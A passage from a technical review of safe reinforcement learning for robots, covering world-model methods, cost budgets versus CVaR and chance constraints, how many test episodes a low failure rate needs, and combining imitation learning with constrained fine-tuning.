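The other problem was balancing a pole on a cart, where Lim and colleagues counted a tilt of more than 9° as unsafe. They plot the share of unsafe episodes at each level of performance but don't report how many violations occurred during training. Among policies that balanced the pole for the full 500 steps, theirs had the lowest share of unsafe episodes in almost every setting. But the method performed poorly in the two settings closest to a robot learning from demonstrations, where it had continuous actions and had to learn the behaviour policy from recorded data.

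### Failing in a world model

With a world model, an agent seems able to fail as often as it needs to without causing harm. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trained a world model to predict future observations, rewards and costs in Safety Gymnasium. One version trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, using an augmented Lagrangian to balance reward and cost.

Two other versions plan before each real step. They simulate many action sequences, scale each sequence's predicted cost up to a full episode, and discard those that exceed the budget. For example, a predicted cost of 0.3 over 15 steps scales to 20 over 1,000 steps, which is within a budget of 25 but over a budget of 2. If too few sequences pass, the planner favours those with the lowest predicted cost.

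After two million training steps on five tasks with camera input, the version with a trained policy had rewards similar to those of LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, and costs 94.3% lower. Huang and colleagues describe the result as nearly zero cost, but it applies to the finished policies. The world model learned from steps that the agent actually took, so it had no examples of costly situations until some of those steps incurred costs.

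Huang and colleagues write that their agents behaved safely from the beginning of training. This is possible when the robot starts away from all obstacles, but the method doesn't guarantee it. The main benefit of a world model is that the agent can practise avoiding a recorded collision thousands of times without causing another. SafeDojo's imagined rollouts also depended on earlier collisions, which its developers had produced in a simulator.

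Accurate predictions are not enough to keep an agent safe either. One method in the comparison planned with the true simulator instead of a learned model, yet it struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short planning horizon and the lack of a critic to estimate safety violations beyond that horizon.

### When a simulator only moves the failures

These methods differ in what they assume and in where the remaining failures happen.

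| Method | What it starts with | What has to be true | Failures it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP | Some safe states and knowledge of how actions change the state | Safety varies as smoothly as assumed | None, with high probability |
| SBSRL | An approximate model and a safe policy | The model's error stays within a known bound | None by design, though the budget may permit some |
| Safe-Support Q-Learning | A safe behaviour policy or safe data | The behaviour policy really is safe | None |
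| SAGUI | A guide trained on the same dangers | Costs are the same in both environments | The guide's own, and an unsafe step before it takes over |
| SafeDreamer | No knowledge of the dangers | The world model predicts costs correctly | Enough to train the world model |

An agent can fail in a simulator without doing any harm, and learn from it, if the simulator contains the same dangers as the real task and the same actions lead to them. The agent fails there as often as it needs to, and the real robot then runs the trained policy. If the simulator is wrong, some of the failures will still happen on the real robot. Suppose a glass tips over at a push of 2 newtons in the simulator but at 1.8 on the real table. An arm rewarded for speed may learn to push with 1.9 newtons, which never tips the glass in training but tips it every time on the real table. Optimisation makes this kind of error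 likely, because the fastest permitted behaviour is often close to the limit.

A known bound on the simulator's error solves that problem. If the designer knows that the simulated tipping force is accurate to within 0.3 newtons, the arm can train with a limit of 1.7 newtons and will not tip the real glass. SBSRL uses its bound $B$ in this way, and Vignola and colleagues mention a simulator as one possible source of the starting model. Somebody still has to establish the bound on the real table, but they can do this without breaking any glasses by starting with gentle pushes and measuring how far the glass leans, as in the wine example. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought to measure. For example, if the simulated glasses are empty, the arm cannot learn about spills from the simulator.

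## What a met cost budget guarantees

After training, designers usually check the average cost per episode against the budget. Suppose the cost is the number of glasses a robot arm breaks, the budget is 1 per episode, and two policies each run for 100 episodes. The first policy breaks one glass in every episode. The second breaks 100 glasses in one episode and none in the other 99. Both average 1, so both meet the budget. But over their worst five episodes, the first policy averages 1 broken glass per episode and the second averages 20.

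A CMDP allows either policy, because it limits only the expected cost. Standard training can produce erratic policies. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) used CPO and a Lagrangian method to train policies to balance a simulated double pendulum. Both methods produced policies that prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The policies met the budget on average, but the cost of individual episodes varied widely.

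### Stricter limits

Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode and $d$ the budget. A chance constraint limits how often an episode may exceed the budget:

$$P(C > d) \le \delta$$

A chance constraint limits how often bad episodes occur, but not how bad they are. With $d = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the erratic policy still passes, and it would pass even if its one bad episode had a cost of a million.

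Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst share of episodes. For the worst 5%, $\alpha$ is 0.95 in

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, C - \nu)\big] \Big\} \le d$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost at which the worst 5% begins. For the erratic policy, this cost is 0, so the formula gives $20 \times 1 = 20$.

A per-step limit applies at every moment instead of to the total:

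$$P\big(c(s_t, a_t) \le d_{\text{step}}\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Kushwaha and colleagues give motor torque and the pressure in a chemical plant as examples, since exceeding the limit on either even once can cause lasting damage. A weaker version limits only the expected cost at each step. Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use this version in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2021). They contrast average speed, which suits a limit on total cost, with collisions, which need a limit at each step.

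Finally, an almost-sure limit on the total requires $P(C \le d) = 1$, so no episode may exceed the budget except with probability zero.

| Quantity | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost above 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| Highest cost | 1 | 100 |

An ordinary budget can sometimes enforce a chance constraint. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode keeps the failure probability at or below 1%. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. If a robot that leaves the safe area stays outside for 50 steps on average, the budget allows it to leave in only one episode in 5,000.

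Discounting has the opposite effect and weakens the guarantee, because a failure late in the episode hardly counts. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves by how much. By its formula, in an episode of 500 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, a nominal limit of 1% guarantees only that failures stay below about 30%. A tighter budget restores the 1% guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

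They did not train on the chance constraint directly, because a signal that records only whether the whole episode was safe tended to stall learning. They suspect the signal was too sparse. CVaR has a similar problem. If only the worst 5% of episodes matter, only five in a batch of 100 provide information about the limit.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An agent can keep a total within a hard limit only if it knows how much of the budget is left. Sauté RL therefore adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state:

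$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma_c}$$

With the cost discount $\gamma_c$ set to 1, as in the experiments, $z$ is the budget minus the costs so far. The agent receives its normal reward while $z$ is at least zero, but once $z$ is negative, it receives a large fixed penalty at every step instead. Any standard algorithm can then maximise this altered reward without a Lagrange multiplier.

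Suppose the arm may touch the glasses lightly three times per attempt. It can take the tight gap between them when it has all three touches left, and go around them when it has none. A policy without $z$ has to act the same way in both cases.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example where such a memory makes a great difference. At each step, an agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and stop. With a hard limit of 5 on damage, the best policy goes left five times and then stops. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, a policy without memory can go left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the policy without memory exceeds 5 units of damage in a third of its episodes and reaches 20 or more in about one in 38. In this example, an agent can meet the stricter limit without losing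 reward if it counts its damage.

In Sootla and colleagues' pendulum swing-up task, the Sauté versions stayed within budget in every test episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions exceeded it in some. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté episodes went over budget, and in a few others the policy gave up much of the task to stay safe, which lowered the average reward. The method can also train one policy for many budgets by drawing the starting budget at random, in this case between 5 and 100, which let the designers choose a budget after training.

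The guarantee of probability one requires an infinite penalty, which no computer can train with. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but at 10,000 or more, some episodes went over budget again, probably because of numerical problems. Sootla and colleagues also acknowledge that the larger state can make learning less efficient and that the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

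### The price in computation

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a budget that must hold at every moment with probability one:

$$P\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le d \;\text{ for all } k\Big) = 1$$

If costs can't be negative, keeping the running total within budget at every step is the same as putting a hard limit on the final total. The two differ for a car that can refuel, because refuelling counts as a negative cost. A limit on the final total alone would allow the car to run out of fuel on the way to the filling station.

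Finding the best policy under this limit is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step the agent takes an item or leaves it. The item's value is the reward for taking it, its weight is the cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard. An ordinary CMDP of the same kind is much easier because linear programming can solve it.

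This difficulty comes from costs with many decimal places, which can add up to a huge number of different totals. But if each step costs 0 or 1 and the budget is 25, the agent needs at most 26 versions of each state, one for each total cost from 0 to 25. McMahan and Zhu show that standard methods then work on the enlarged problem. They also give an efficient approximation for many other cases, provided the agent may exceed the budget slightly.

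### The price in reward

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) also adds the cost so far to the state, but replaces Sauté RL's very large penalty with an adjustable one. Its method subtracts nothing from the reward in episodes well within budget, whereas a Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty for every unit of cost. In one version, the penalty for going over budget is $\lambda(C - d)$, which grows with the overrun.

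They illustrate the advantage with three routes and a budget of 4. Two routes each earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. A hard limit permits only the third route, while the penalty method earns 4. But the extra reward comes from requiring the agent to take each route at least 10% of the time, a rule that wasn't applied to the hard-limit policy. The best policy under an expected budget of 4 would take the third route half the time and the other two the rest of the time, earning 5.5. The example therefore shows how much reward a hard limit can give up, but it is poor evidence for the penalty method.

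The experiments are better evidence. On two navigation tasks with a cost budget of 15, the method earned the highest reward among those that kept their average cost within budget. CPO earned about as much reward but exceeded the budget. Jiang and colleagues criticise rival methods for relying on error-prone estimates of future cost, but their own version for continuous actions also uses such an estimate to choose actions.

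Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured the price of strictness more directly. Their method, UCP, combines the remaining budget with a Lagrange multiplier and limits the expected excess:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, C - d)\big] \le 0$$

With a budget of 1, the expected excess is 0 for the steady policy and 0.99 for the erratic one. The expected excess is the cost above a fixed budget, averaged over all episodes. Jiang and colleagues call it CVaR, which is a different quantity. Because the excess depends on how costs are spread, UCP's critic predicts the whole distribution of future reward and cost.

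Taken literally, the formula allows no episode to exceed the budget, so no policy can satisfy it with the margin that Slater's condition requires. UCP therefore allows a small positive excess.

The table gives results for CarGoal with a budget of 25. In CarGoal, a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained each version five times and tested every resulting policy in 1,000 episodes.

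| Limit on | Budget in training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess (UCP) | Random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess | Fixed at 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost | Random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average cost | Fixed at 25 | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average cost, no remaining budget in the state | Fixed at 25 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

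All five versions meet the benchmark's limit, but the three that limit only the average exceed 25 in about a third of their episodes. Limiting the excess makes these episodes much rarer and also milder.

Among the versions trained on random budgets, this strictness lowers return by only 0.7 points, but the gap is small because random budgets had already lowered the return of the average-cost version. Compared with the best average-cost policy, UCP loses nearly 10% of the return, and the fixed-budget version loses 18%. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on the harm done when an episode goes over budget. Avoiding a few extra seconds in a danger zone may not be worth 18% of the robot's work, but preventing an injury would be.

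A very strict cost limit can stop an agent from doing the task without bringing the cost to zero. On a harder version of the task with separate limits for three kinds of cost, the car's return was −0.33 when all three limits were zero, compared with 14.15 when each was 15. With the limits at zero, the car still incurred an average cost of 4.3.

### How a robot can meet its limit and still be unsafe

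A stricter limit doesn't help if the number it limits is wrong.

The cost signal may omit a danger, as when it counts broken glasses but not spilled wine. It can also hide a danger by adding it to others. On the harder car task, the benchmark's single cost combines entering hazard zones, touching vases and moving vases, so the designer can't tell from a total of 17 whether the car hit anything. Separate limits make this visible, and they also worked better here. With a limit of 15 on each cost, the car earned a reward of 14.15 with a total cost of 12.45, while UCP with a single limit earned 12.5 with a cost of 17.2.

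The estimate of the cost may also be wrong. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm keeps violations throughout training below a bound with two parts. The first comes from measuring cost on a limited number of episodes and shrinks slowly as that number grows. The second comes from bias in the estimates, which more episodes don't reduce. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates of at most 1 per parameter, a permitted error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 320 million episodes per update. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this requirement and that they have no tight limits on the bias. Learned predictors of cost add another source of error, and SafeDojo acknowledges that meeting a budget on predicted contact doesn't establish that the original constraint holds in deployment.

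Finally, the robot may work in conditions that differ from training. Mestres and colleagues varied friction, pushes and sensor errors in simulation before they moved their policies to a humanoid robot and a small drone. The real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, which is encouraging, but the demonstration didn't measure a failure rate. Training on varied conditions also means that the constraint applies only to the average across them. Suppose 5% of training episodes have a wet floor, and the robot falls in 20% of those and never on a dry floor. Its overall failure rate is 1%, but in a building where the floor is always wet it is 20%.

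New test episodes can reveal a wrong cost estimate, and tests on the real robot can reveal that conditions differ from those in training. If these tests record only the same cost signal, they will not reveal a danger that the signal omits.

### How many tests a low failure rate needs

If every episode fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough episodes that a robot with exactly that failure rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

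$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

So the claim takes about 3,000 episodes without a single failure. For other low rates, the number is roughly $3/p$.

Even a robot that is good enough will often fail this test. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 episodes without a failure. A tester who plans to allow one failure needs about 4,740 episodes to support the same claim.

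At two minutes per attempt, including the time to reset the table, 3,000 attempts take 100 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million would take a single robot more than eleven years. The attempts must also resemble the robot's future work. Three thousand attempts with the glasses in the same place support a claim only about that arrangement. Further training produces a new policy, which needs its own test.

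Sootla and colleagues tested each policy on 100 episodes. If no episode goes over budget, this supports a violation rate below about 3% for that policy. Pooling all five training runs lowers this bound to 0.6% for the average policy. Both figures are respectable, but they are far from the "probability one" that Sootla and colleagues use to describe their results.

Rare failures also make the average cost hard to check. Suppose the erratic policy has a 1% chance of a disaster in each episode, and each disaster has a cost of 10,000, so the true average is 100 per episode. A test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no disasters. The measured average would then be zero, and the policy would appear to be well within budget.

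### In defence of expected cost

Expected cost is popular partly because it fits Lagrangian methods well, as Wachi and colleagues point out. Chance constraints are harder to handle, and most methods for them rely on approximations or extra assumptions.

Average cost is also the right measure for frequent, minor harms. Suppose a warehouse robot scuffs half a box per trip on average, with a standard deviation of one box. Over 10,000 independent trips, it will scuff about 5,000 boxes, give or take 100. The owner pays for the total, so a limit on the worst trips would reduce reward with almost no benefit.

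The contrast between the steady and erratic policies also disappears if each failure costs 1 and ends the episode, because an undiscounted budget then limits the probability of failure. A designer can also give severe failures a higher cost, but must then decide how many scuffed boxes are as bad as one injury, which many people would rather not do. A separate budget for injuries avoids this comparison.

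Stricter limits may also be impossible to meet. Even the delivery robot's slow route ends in a crash 1% of the time, so no policy can meet an almost-sure limit of zero crashes. The robot's designers would have to find a safer route, build a better robot or cancel the deliveries.

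## Can joint optimisation be carried over to imitation learning?

Joint optimisation may not suit policies trained by imitation, for two reasons. Demonstrations may lack the information that joint optimisation learns from, and even if designers add it, standard safe reinforcement learning may ruin the skills that the policy learned by imitation. The first concern is justified for plain behaviour cloning, though designers can supply the missing information in several ways. The evidence for the second comes mainly from a single paper, and other results contradict the strongest version of its claim.

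### What demonstrations lack

Besides the camera images and commands in the demonstrations, PPO-Lagrangian would need a reward for delivering the box, a safety cost for breaking a glass, the chance to try out the policy's own actions, and at least some attempts in which a glass breaks.

Labelling the recordings for safety doesn't help if every attempt went well. The failure label $I(s)$ is then 0 in every state, and the safety critic's equation reduces to

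$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

A critic that predicts zero risk for every action satisfies this equation exactly on all of the data. It gives the same score to a careful detour and a push straight into the glasses. A mask based on this critic blocks no actions. Because the predicted risk is always below the threshold, a Lagrange multiplier tied to it falls to zero, and the policy then trains on reward alone. Adding more successful demonstrations doesn't help, because a prediction of zero fits those too.

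A deliberately pessimistic critic, like the one in CSC, would predict a risk of failure for some actions even if it trained only on successes. But those would be the unfamiliar ones, many of which are harmless.

Demonstrations can reveal a danger indirectly if the reward is known. Suppose the person always steers round the glasses, although the straight path would save three seconds. If the designer knows that speed earns reward, the detour suggests that something rules out the straight path. Without knowing the reward, the designer has less reason to think so, because the detour could just be a habit. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) presents a method that uses recorded rewards to infer constraints from demonstrations.

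### Errors that build up

Behaviour cloning trains a policy only in states the demonstrator reached. If the policy has a 1% chance of an error at each step, independently of earlier steps, its chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

A single error need not matter, but it can take the arm to a position that no demonstration contains, where further errors are more likely. Researchers call this compounding error. If the policy gets back on course immediately, it spends an average of one step in 100 off course. If it never gets back, the average is

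$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \big(1 - 0.99^t\big) \approx 37$$

A policy that learns by practising doesn't have the same blind spot, because it trains in the states that its own errors lead to. *PAC-ACT* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on a simulated arm that has to touch four regions along the edge of a rubber-and-metal part. A policy cloned from 800 demonstrations succeeded in 60% of runs, and doubling the number of demonstrations raised this only to 66%. Training the 800-demonstration policy further with reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 100%.

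The cloned policy's errors were also dangerous. Its training had not penalised force, and in one run it reached an unfamiliar state and pushed its tool into the table with a force of 8,452 newtons, when the safety limit was 60.

### Adding examples of bad behaviour

*SafeMIL* (2025) points out that ordinary imitation learning implicitly assumes the demonstrations are safe. *SafeDICE* (Jang et al., 2023) instead uses a few demonstrations labelled as bad, alongside many unlabelled ones that mix good and bad behaviour. Black-box recordings from crashed cars could serve as the bad examples.

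SafeDICE estimates how often each combination of state and action would occur if the bad behaviour were absent, and trains the policy to match that. In simplified form, the calculation is a subtraction:

$$d_{\text{good}}(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{all}}(s,a) - w\, d_{\text{bad}}(s,a)}{1-w}$$

Here each $d$ is a frequency and $w$ is the share of bad behaviour in the unlabelled data. Suppose a quarter of the unlabelled recordings are bad, and the arm pushes straight ahead in all of the bad ones and in 30% of the recordings overall. The corrected frequency of pushing straight ahead is $(0.30 - 0.25)/0.75$, or about 7%, so the policy mostly learns the detour.

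The result depends on whether the labelled examples include the relevant mistake. If they show only spilled wine and no straight pushes, the same formula gives $0.30/0.75 = 40\%$, and the policy pushes into the glasses more often than the recordings show.

Jang et al. report that SafeDICE met its cost constraint without earning less reward than other imitation methods. *DexDICE* (2026) found that SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks, and attributes this to bad examples that covered too little of the unsafe behaviour. The developers of a rival method ran that comparison and call it exploratory, but the explanation is consistent with the arithmetic above.

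The same comparison included three methods trained with full information about rewards and costs. They stayed within the limit on 30 to 35 of the 38 tasks, though with a notable loss of reward. So a policy can learn to stay within a limit from a fixed dataset if the dataset includes reward and cost labels.

Recordings also can't always be sorted into good and bad. *OSIL* (2026) is designed for unlabelled recordings that all earn high reward but differ in cost. However, none of these methods runs the policy in the environment during training, so the policy doesn't encounter the states that its own errors would lead to.

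### Using the learner's own mistakes

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither safety labels nor a record of the expert's actions. It builds on adversarial imitation, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator scores like the expert's.

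Their discriminator is a barrier function $h(s)$. AEGIS calculates such a function from the shapes of the gripper and the obstacle, but here a network learns it. A movement from $s$ to $s'$ gets the score

$$q(s,s') = h(s') - h(s) + \alpha(h(s))$$

With $\alpha(h) = 0.2h$, a movement that lowers $h$ from 1 to 0.9 scores +0.1, while one that lowers it to 0.7 scores −0.1 because it approaches the boundary too fast.

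Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts in a simulator, and the algorithm stores the states it passes through.
2. The discriminator learns to give the expert's states a positive $h$ and the learner's states a negative one, and to score the expert's movements higher.
3. The learner trains on a reward based on $q$.

The learner thus supplies the bad examples. When it drives into a wall, it reaches states that are not in the expert's data, so $h$ becomes negative there.

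The tests used a small wheeled robot. GAIL learns a policy network, while MPAIL plans the robot's movements. In simulation, the researchers added a wall that was absent during training. On the real robot, each method had 20 runs.

| Method | Simulated runs with a collision | Real runs with a collision | Real runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
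| MPAIL | 12.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The result for MPAIL with a barrier is encouraging because it avoided the obstacles and usually reached the goal. However, twenty runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of nearly 14%. GAIL with a barrier also had no collisions, but this is less encouraging because it reached the goal only once. In the simulated test, a third method, AIRL, had no collisions even without a barrier.

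The method assumes that whatever the learner does is unsafe, even if it merely differs from the demonstrations. If every demonstration passes the glasses on the left, the barrier may classify an equally safe route on the right as dangerous. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that narrow demonstrations can make the method too conservative. The learner also kept colliding during training, though less and less often, so the method needs a simulator or some other place where collisions do little harm.

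### Turning demonstrations into a reward

Demonstrations can also supply a reward. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Asayesh, Darani and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy cloned from them to predict the robot's next few movements, converts these into a target position for the gripper, and rewards a second policy for approaching it. The reward for completing the task is larger, so the second policy can depart from the cloned one where that works better.

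In a simulated task with tight insertions, TIGER's policy succeeded in 93% of runs, compared with 78% for the same reinforcement learning method without the extra reward and 10% for the cloned policy. Most of the cloned policy's failures came at the final insertion, so its predictions were still useful up to that point. TIGER's training objective includes no safety cost, but the results show that a mediocre imitator can help a reinforcement learner.

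### Failure-Aware RL

Suppose the designers now have a pretrained policy, a reward, a safety cost and a place to practise. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, argue that standard safe reinforcement learning still does badly. Their own method, FARL, adapts Recovery RL to pretrained policies. Before practice begins, it trains three components:

- a task policy, from demonstrations of the task
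- a recovery policy, from demonstrations of how to avoid or escape near-failures
- a world model, from demonstrations of the task and of failures

Both policies start with behaviour cloning and then improve through reinforcement learning on the recorded data, so the policy that FARL fine-tunes has not learned purely by imitation.

At each step of practice, the world model simulates the next $H$ steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted failures:

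$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\; \hat c(z_i, a_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the predicted state in compressed form, $a_i$ is the task policy's action and $\hat c$ is the predicted failure signal. The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ works as in SQRL's critic. If $C_H$ exceeds a threshold, the robot takes the recovery policy's action. The task policy keeps learning with PPO, while the recovery policy and the world model stay fixed.

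When a recovery action interrupts the task policy, Recovery RL records the action that the task policy proposed, while FARL records the recovery action that the robot carried out. FARL's task policy can then learn the correction directly, but this departs from PPO's usual assumption that the actions in its data come from the policy in training.

Li and colleagues also prove that these corrections improve the policy. Their lower bound on the extra improvement is

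$$p\,\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

minus a term that grows with $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$, the probability that a recovery action is itself unsafe. Here $p$ is the probability that the task policy picks a risky action, and $\delta$ is how much better safe actions are for the task. With $p = 0.1$, $\delta = 2$ and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}} = 0.05$, the main term is 0.19. But the proof assumes that $\delta$ is positive. It therefore excludes the conflict that makes safe reinforcement learning necessary, where the risky push past the glasses earns more than the detour.

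### Fewer failures during practice

The simulated tests used FailureBench, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from an existing set of robot-arm tasks. A failure is an event that would need a person to step in.

| Task | Failure |
|---|---|
| Bounded Push: push a puck to a target | The puck leaves the workspace |
| Bounded Soccer: hit a ball into a goal | The ball leaves the marked area |
| Fragile Push Wall: push a fragile object to a target behind a wall | The object hits the wall |
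| Obstructed Push: push an object past a vase | The robot or object hits the vase |

For each task, FARL used 20 medium-quality task demonstrations, 120 scripted recoveries, and between 20,000 and 200,000 recorded steps containing failures. The researchers produced the failures by adding noise to the pretrained policy's actions.

Over a million steps of fine-tuning, FARL failed in 43.6% fewer episodes than Uni-O4, the training method it builds on, which has no protection against failure. FARL still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes per task. Replacing its world model with a critic like Recovery RL's increased failures on all four tasks, by 92% on Bounded Soccer. Using the world model to predict a few steps ahead evidently helped when a ball was rolling.

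On a real arm, FARL reduced failures by 73.1% over 50 training episodes on each of three tasks. Each unsafe step counts as a failure, so one bad episode can add several. Collecting the demonstrations took a person only 30 to 60 minutes per task.

The evidence for better performance on the real arm is weaker. The abstract reports an average improvement of 11.3%, which matches FARL's gain over its own starting policy. Uni-O4 gained 15% by the same measure. FARL's final returns were still about 9% higher than Uni-O4's on average, but its starting returns were higher too, and the scores varied widely.

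### The case for incompatibility

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policy with three standard methods for safe reinforcement learning. The table shows the average return over three runs after fine-tuning, with the reported spread.

| Method | Bounded Push | Bounded Soccer | Fragile Push Wall | Obstructed Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARL | 4,594 ± 51 | 2,277 ± 554 | 3,220 ± 67 | 1,227 ± 12 |
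| PPO-Lagrangian | 421 ± 841 | 405 ± 335 | 269 ± 696 | 544 ± 388 |
| P3O | 95 ± 62 | 599 ± 654 | −279 ± 531 | 456 ± 349 |
| CPO | 156 ± 212 | 693 ± 268 | −995 ± 1,140 | 47 ± 37 |

They conclude that the results suggest a "fundamental incompatibility" between standard safe reinforcement learning and pretrained policies. They propose that this is because the safe methods' objectives pull the policy away from the behaviour it has already learned.

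Joint optimisation could well make a pretrained arm lose its skill. Suppose the arm fails in 40% of its attempts and the safety constraint allows 5%. CPO would probably ignore the reward at first and take steps that only reduce failures. PPO-Lagrangian would keep raising the penalty for failure. The quickest way to reduce failures may be to stop pushing, and neither objective contains a term that protects the pretrained skill. Once the arm stops pushing, it no longer produces the successful attempts it could relearn the task from.

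The gap in returns is also too large to be due to chance on most of the tasks. But several other explanations fit the results in the table just as well.

In the comparison, FARL and its rivals started from the same task policy, but only FARL also had recovery demonstrations and recorded failures. PPO-Lagrangian could have used the recorded failures to train its cost network before practice began.

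The researchers give no failure counts for the three competing methods. A method that obeys a strict limit may earn little reward because it is cautious, in which case it is working as intended. CPO's return of −995 suggests that caution was not the only cause, but only the failure counts could show whether these methods' lower returns came with any gain in safety.

Results also varied widely between runs. PPO-Lagrangian's spread on Bounded Push was twice its average, although every run began with the same policy. That looks more like unstable training than a fixed incompatibility. Li and colleagues say they tuned the competing methods carefully, but three runs is a small sample for methods that vary this much.

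Finally, the table has no results for the same safe methods trained from scratch. If PPO-Lagrangian also reached only about 400 that way, pretraining would not be the cause of its poor result.

### Counterevidence from VLA models

In the tests for *SafeDojo*, SafeVLA's Lagrangian training raised the safe success rate on Level I from 39% to 45% for a policy that had learned only from demonstrations. This result bears more directly on imitation learning than FARL's comparison, in which the policy had already had some reinforcement learning.

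SafeDojo's own policy gained 14 points on the same tasks. Its training objective has an optional penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but the developers set it to zero. Clipping alone kept each update small enough to preserve the pretrained skill.

These results show that joint optimisation and imitation learning are not always incompatible, but combining them may still often be difficult. Fine-tuning was short, which gave the policy less time to forget, and a large VLA model may be harder to degrade than a small network trained on 20 demonstrations. In SAGUI's experiments, pretraining under a constraint made later training no safer, which also suggests that a good starting policy can lose its advantages quickly.

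The difficulty also arises without safety constraints. TIGER had no cost budget, yet its success rate on a real arm dropped temporarily when its pretrained policy began further training. Asayesh and colleagues also tested DSRL, a method that leaves the cloned policy frozen and learns only which random noise to feed into it. DSRL rarely left the permitted area or triggered a controller failure, but it succeeded in only 20% of attempts to insert an object into a rotating slot, compared with 90% for TIGER. Freezing the policy prevents forgetting but limits further learning. Each method had only two training runs on the real arm.

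### Changing fewer weights

Low-rank fine-tuning is a compromise between freezing a policy and retraining all of it. The original weights $W_0$ of each layer stay fixed, and training changes only two small matrices whose product is added to them:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, $W_0$ contains 65,536 numbers. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so training adjusts only 512 numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the policy initially behaves exactly as it did before.

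*SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) combined rank-1 fine-tuning with a recovery policy on a four-legged robot. The table shows the average number of failures during fine-tuning over four runs.

| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All weights, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank 1, with recovery policy | 0 | 2.0 |

The last two rows use the same recovery policy, so the difference between them comes from how the policy was updated. The jumping results are less certain because the paper's text doesn't match its table. The text reports 27 failures where the table has 17.5, and none for SLowRL where the table has 2.

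The robot's original policy was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, not by imitation. SLowRL is therefore evidence that small updates protect a policy pretrained with RL, and they may or may not protect a cloned one. Low rank limits the directions in which the weights can change but not how far they move, so it can't guarantee that a policy keeps its skills.

Daneshmand and colleagues also found that the value network has to adapt. When they kept it frozen, its error stayed at 0.2 instead of falling to 0.007, and the policy never learned to move well. A value network trained under the old physics gives wrong estimates of which actions are good, and the policy learns from them. An untrained cost network could cause the same problem for PPO-Lagrangian at the start of fine-tuning.

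### Staying close to the demonstrations

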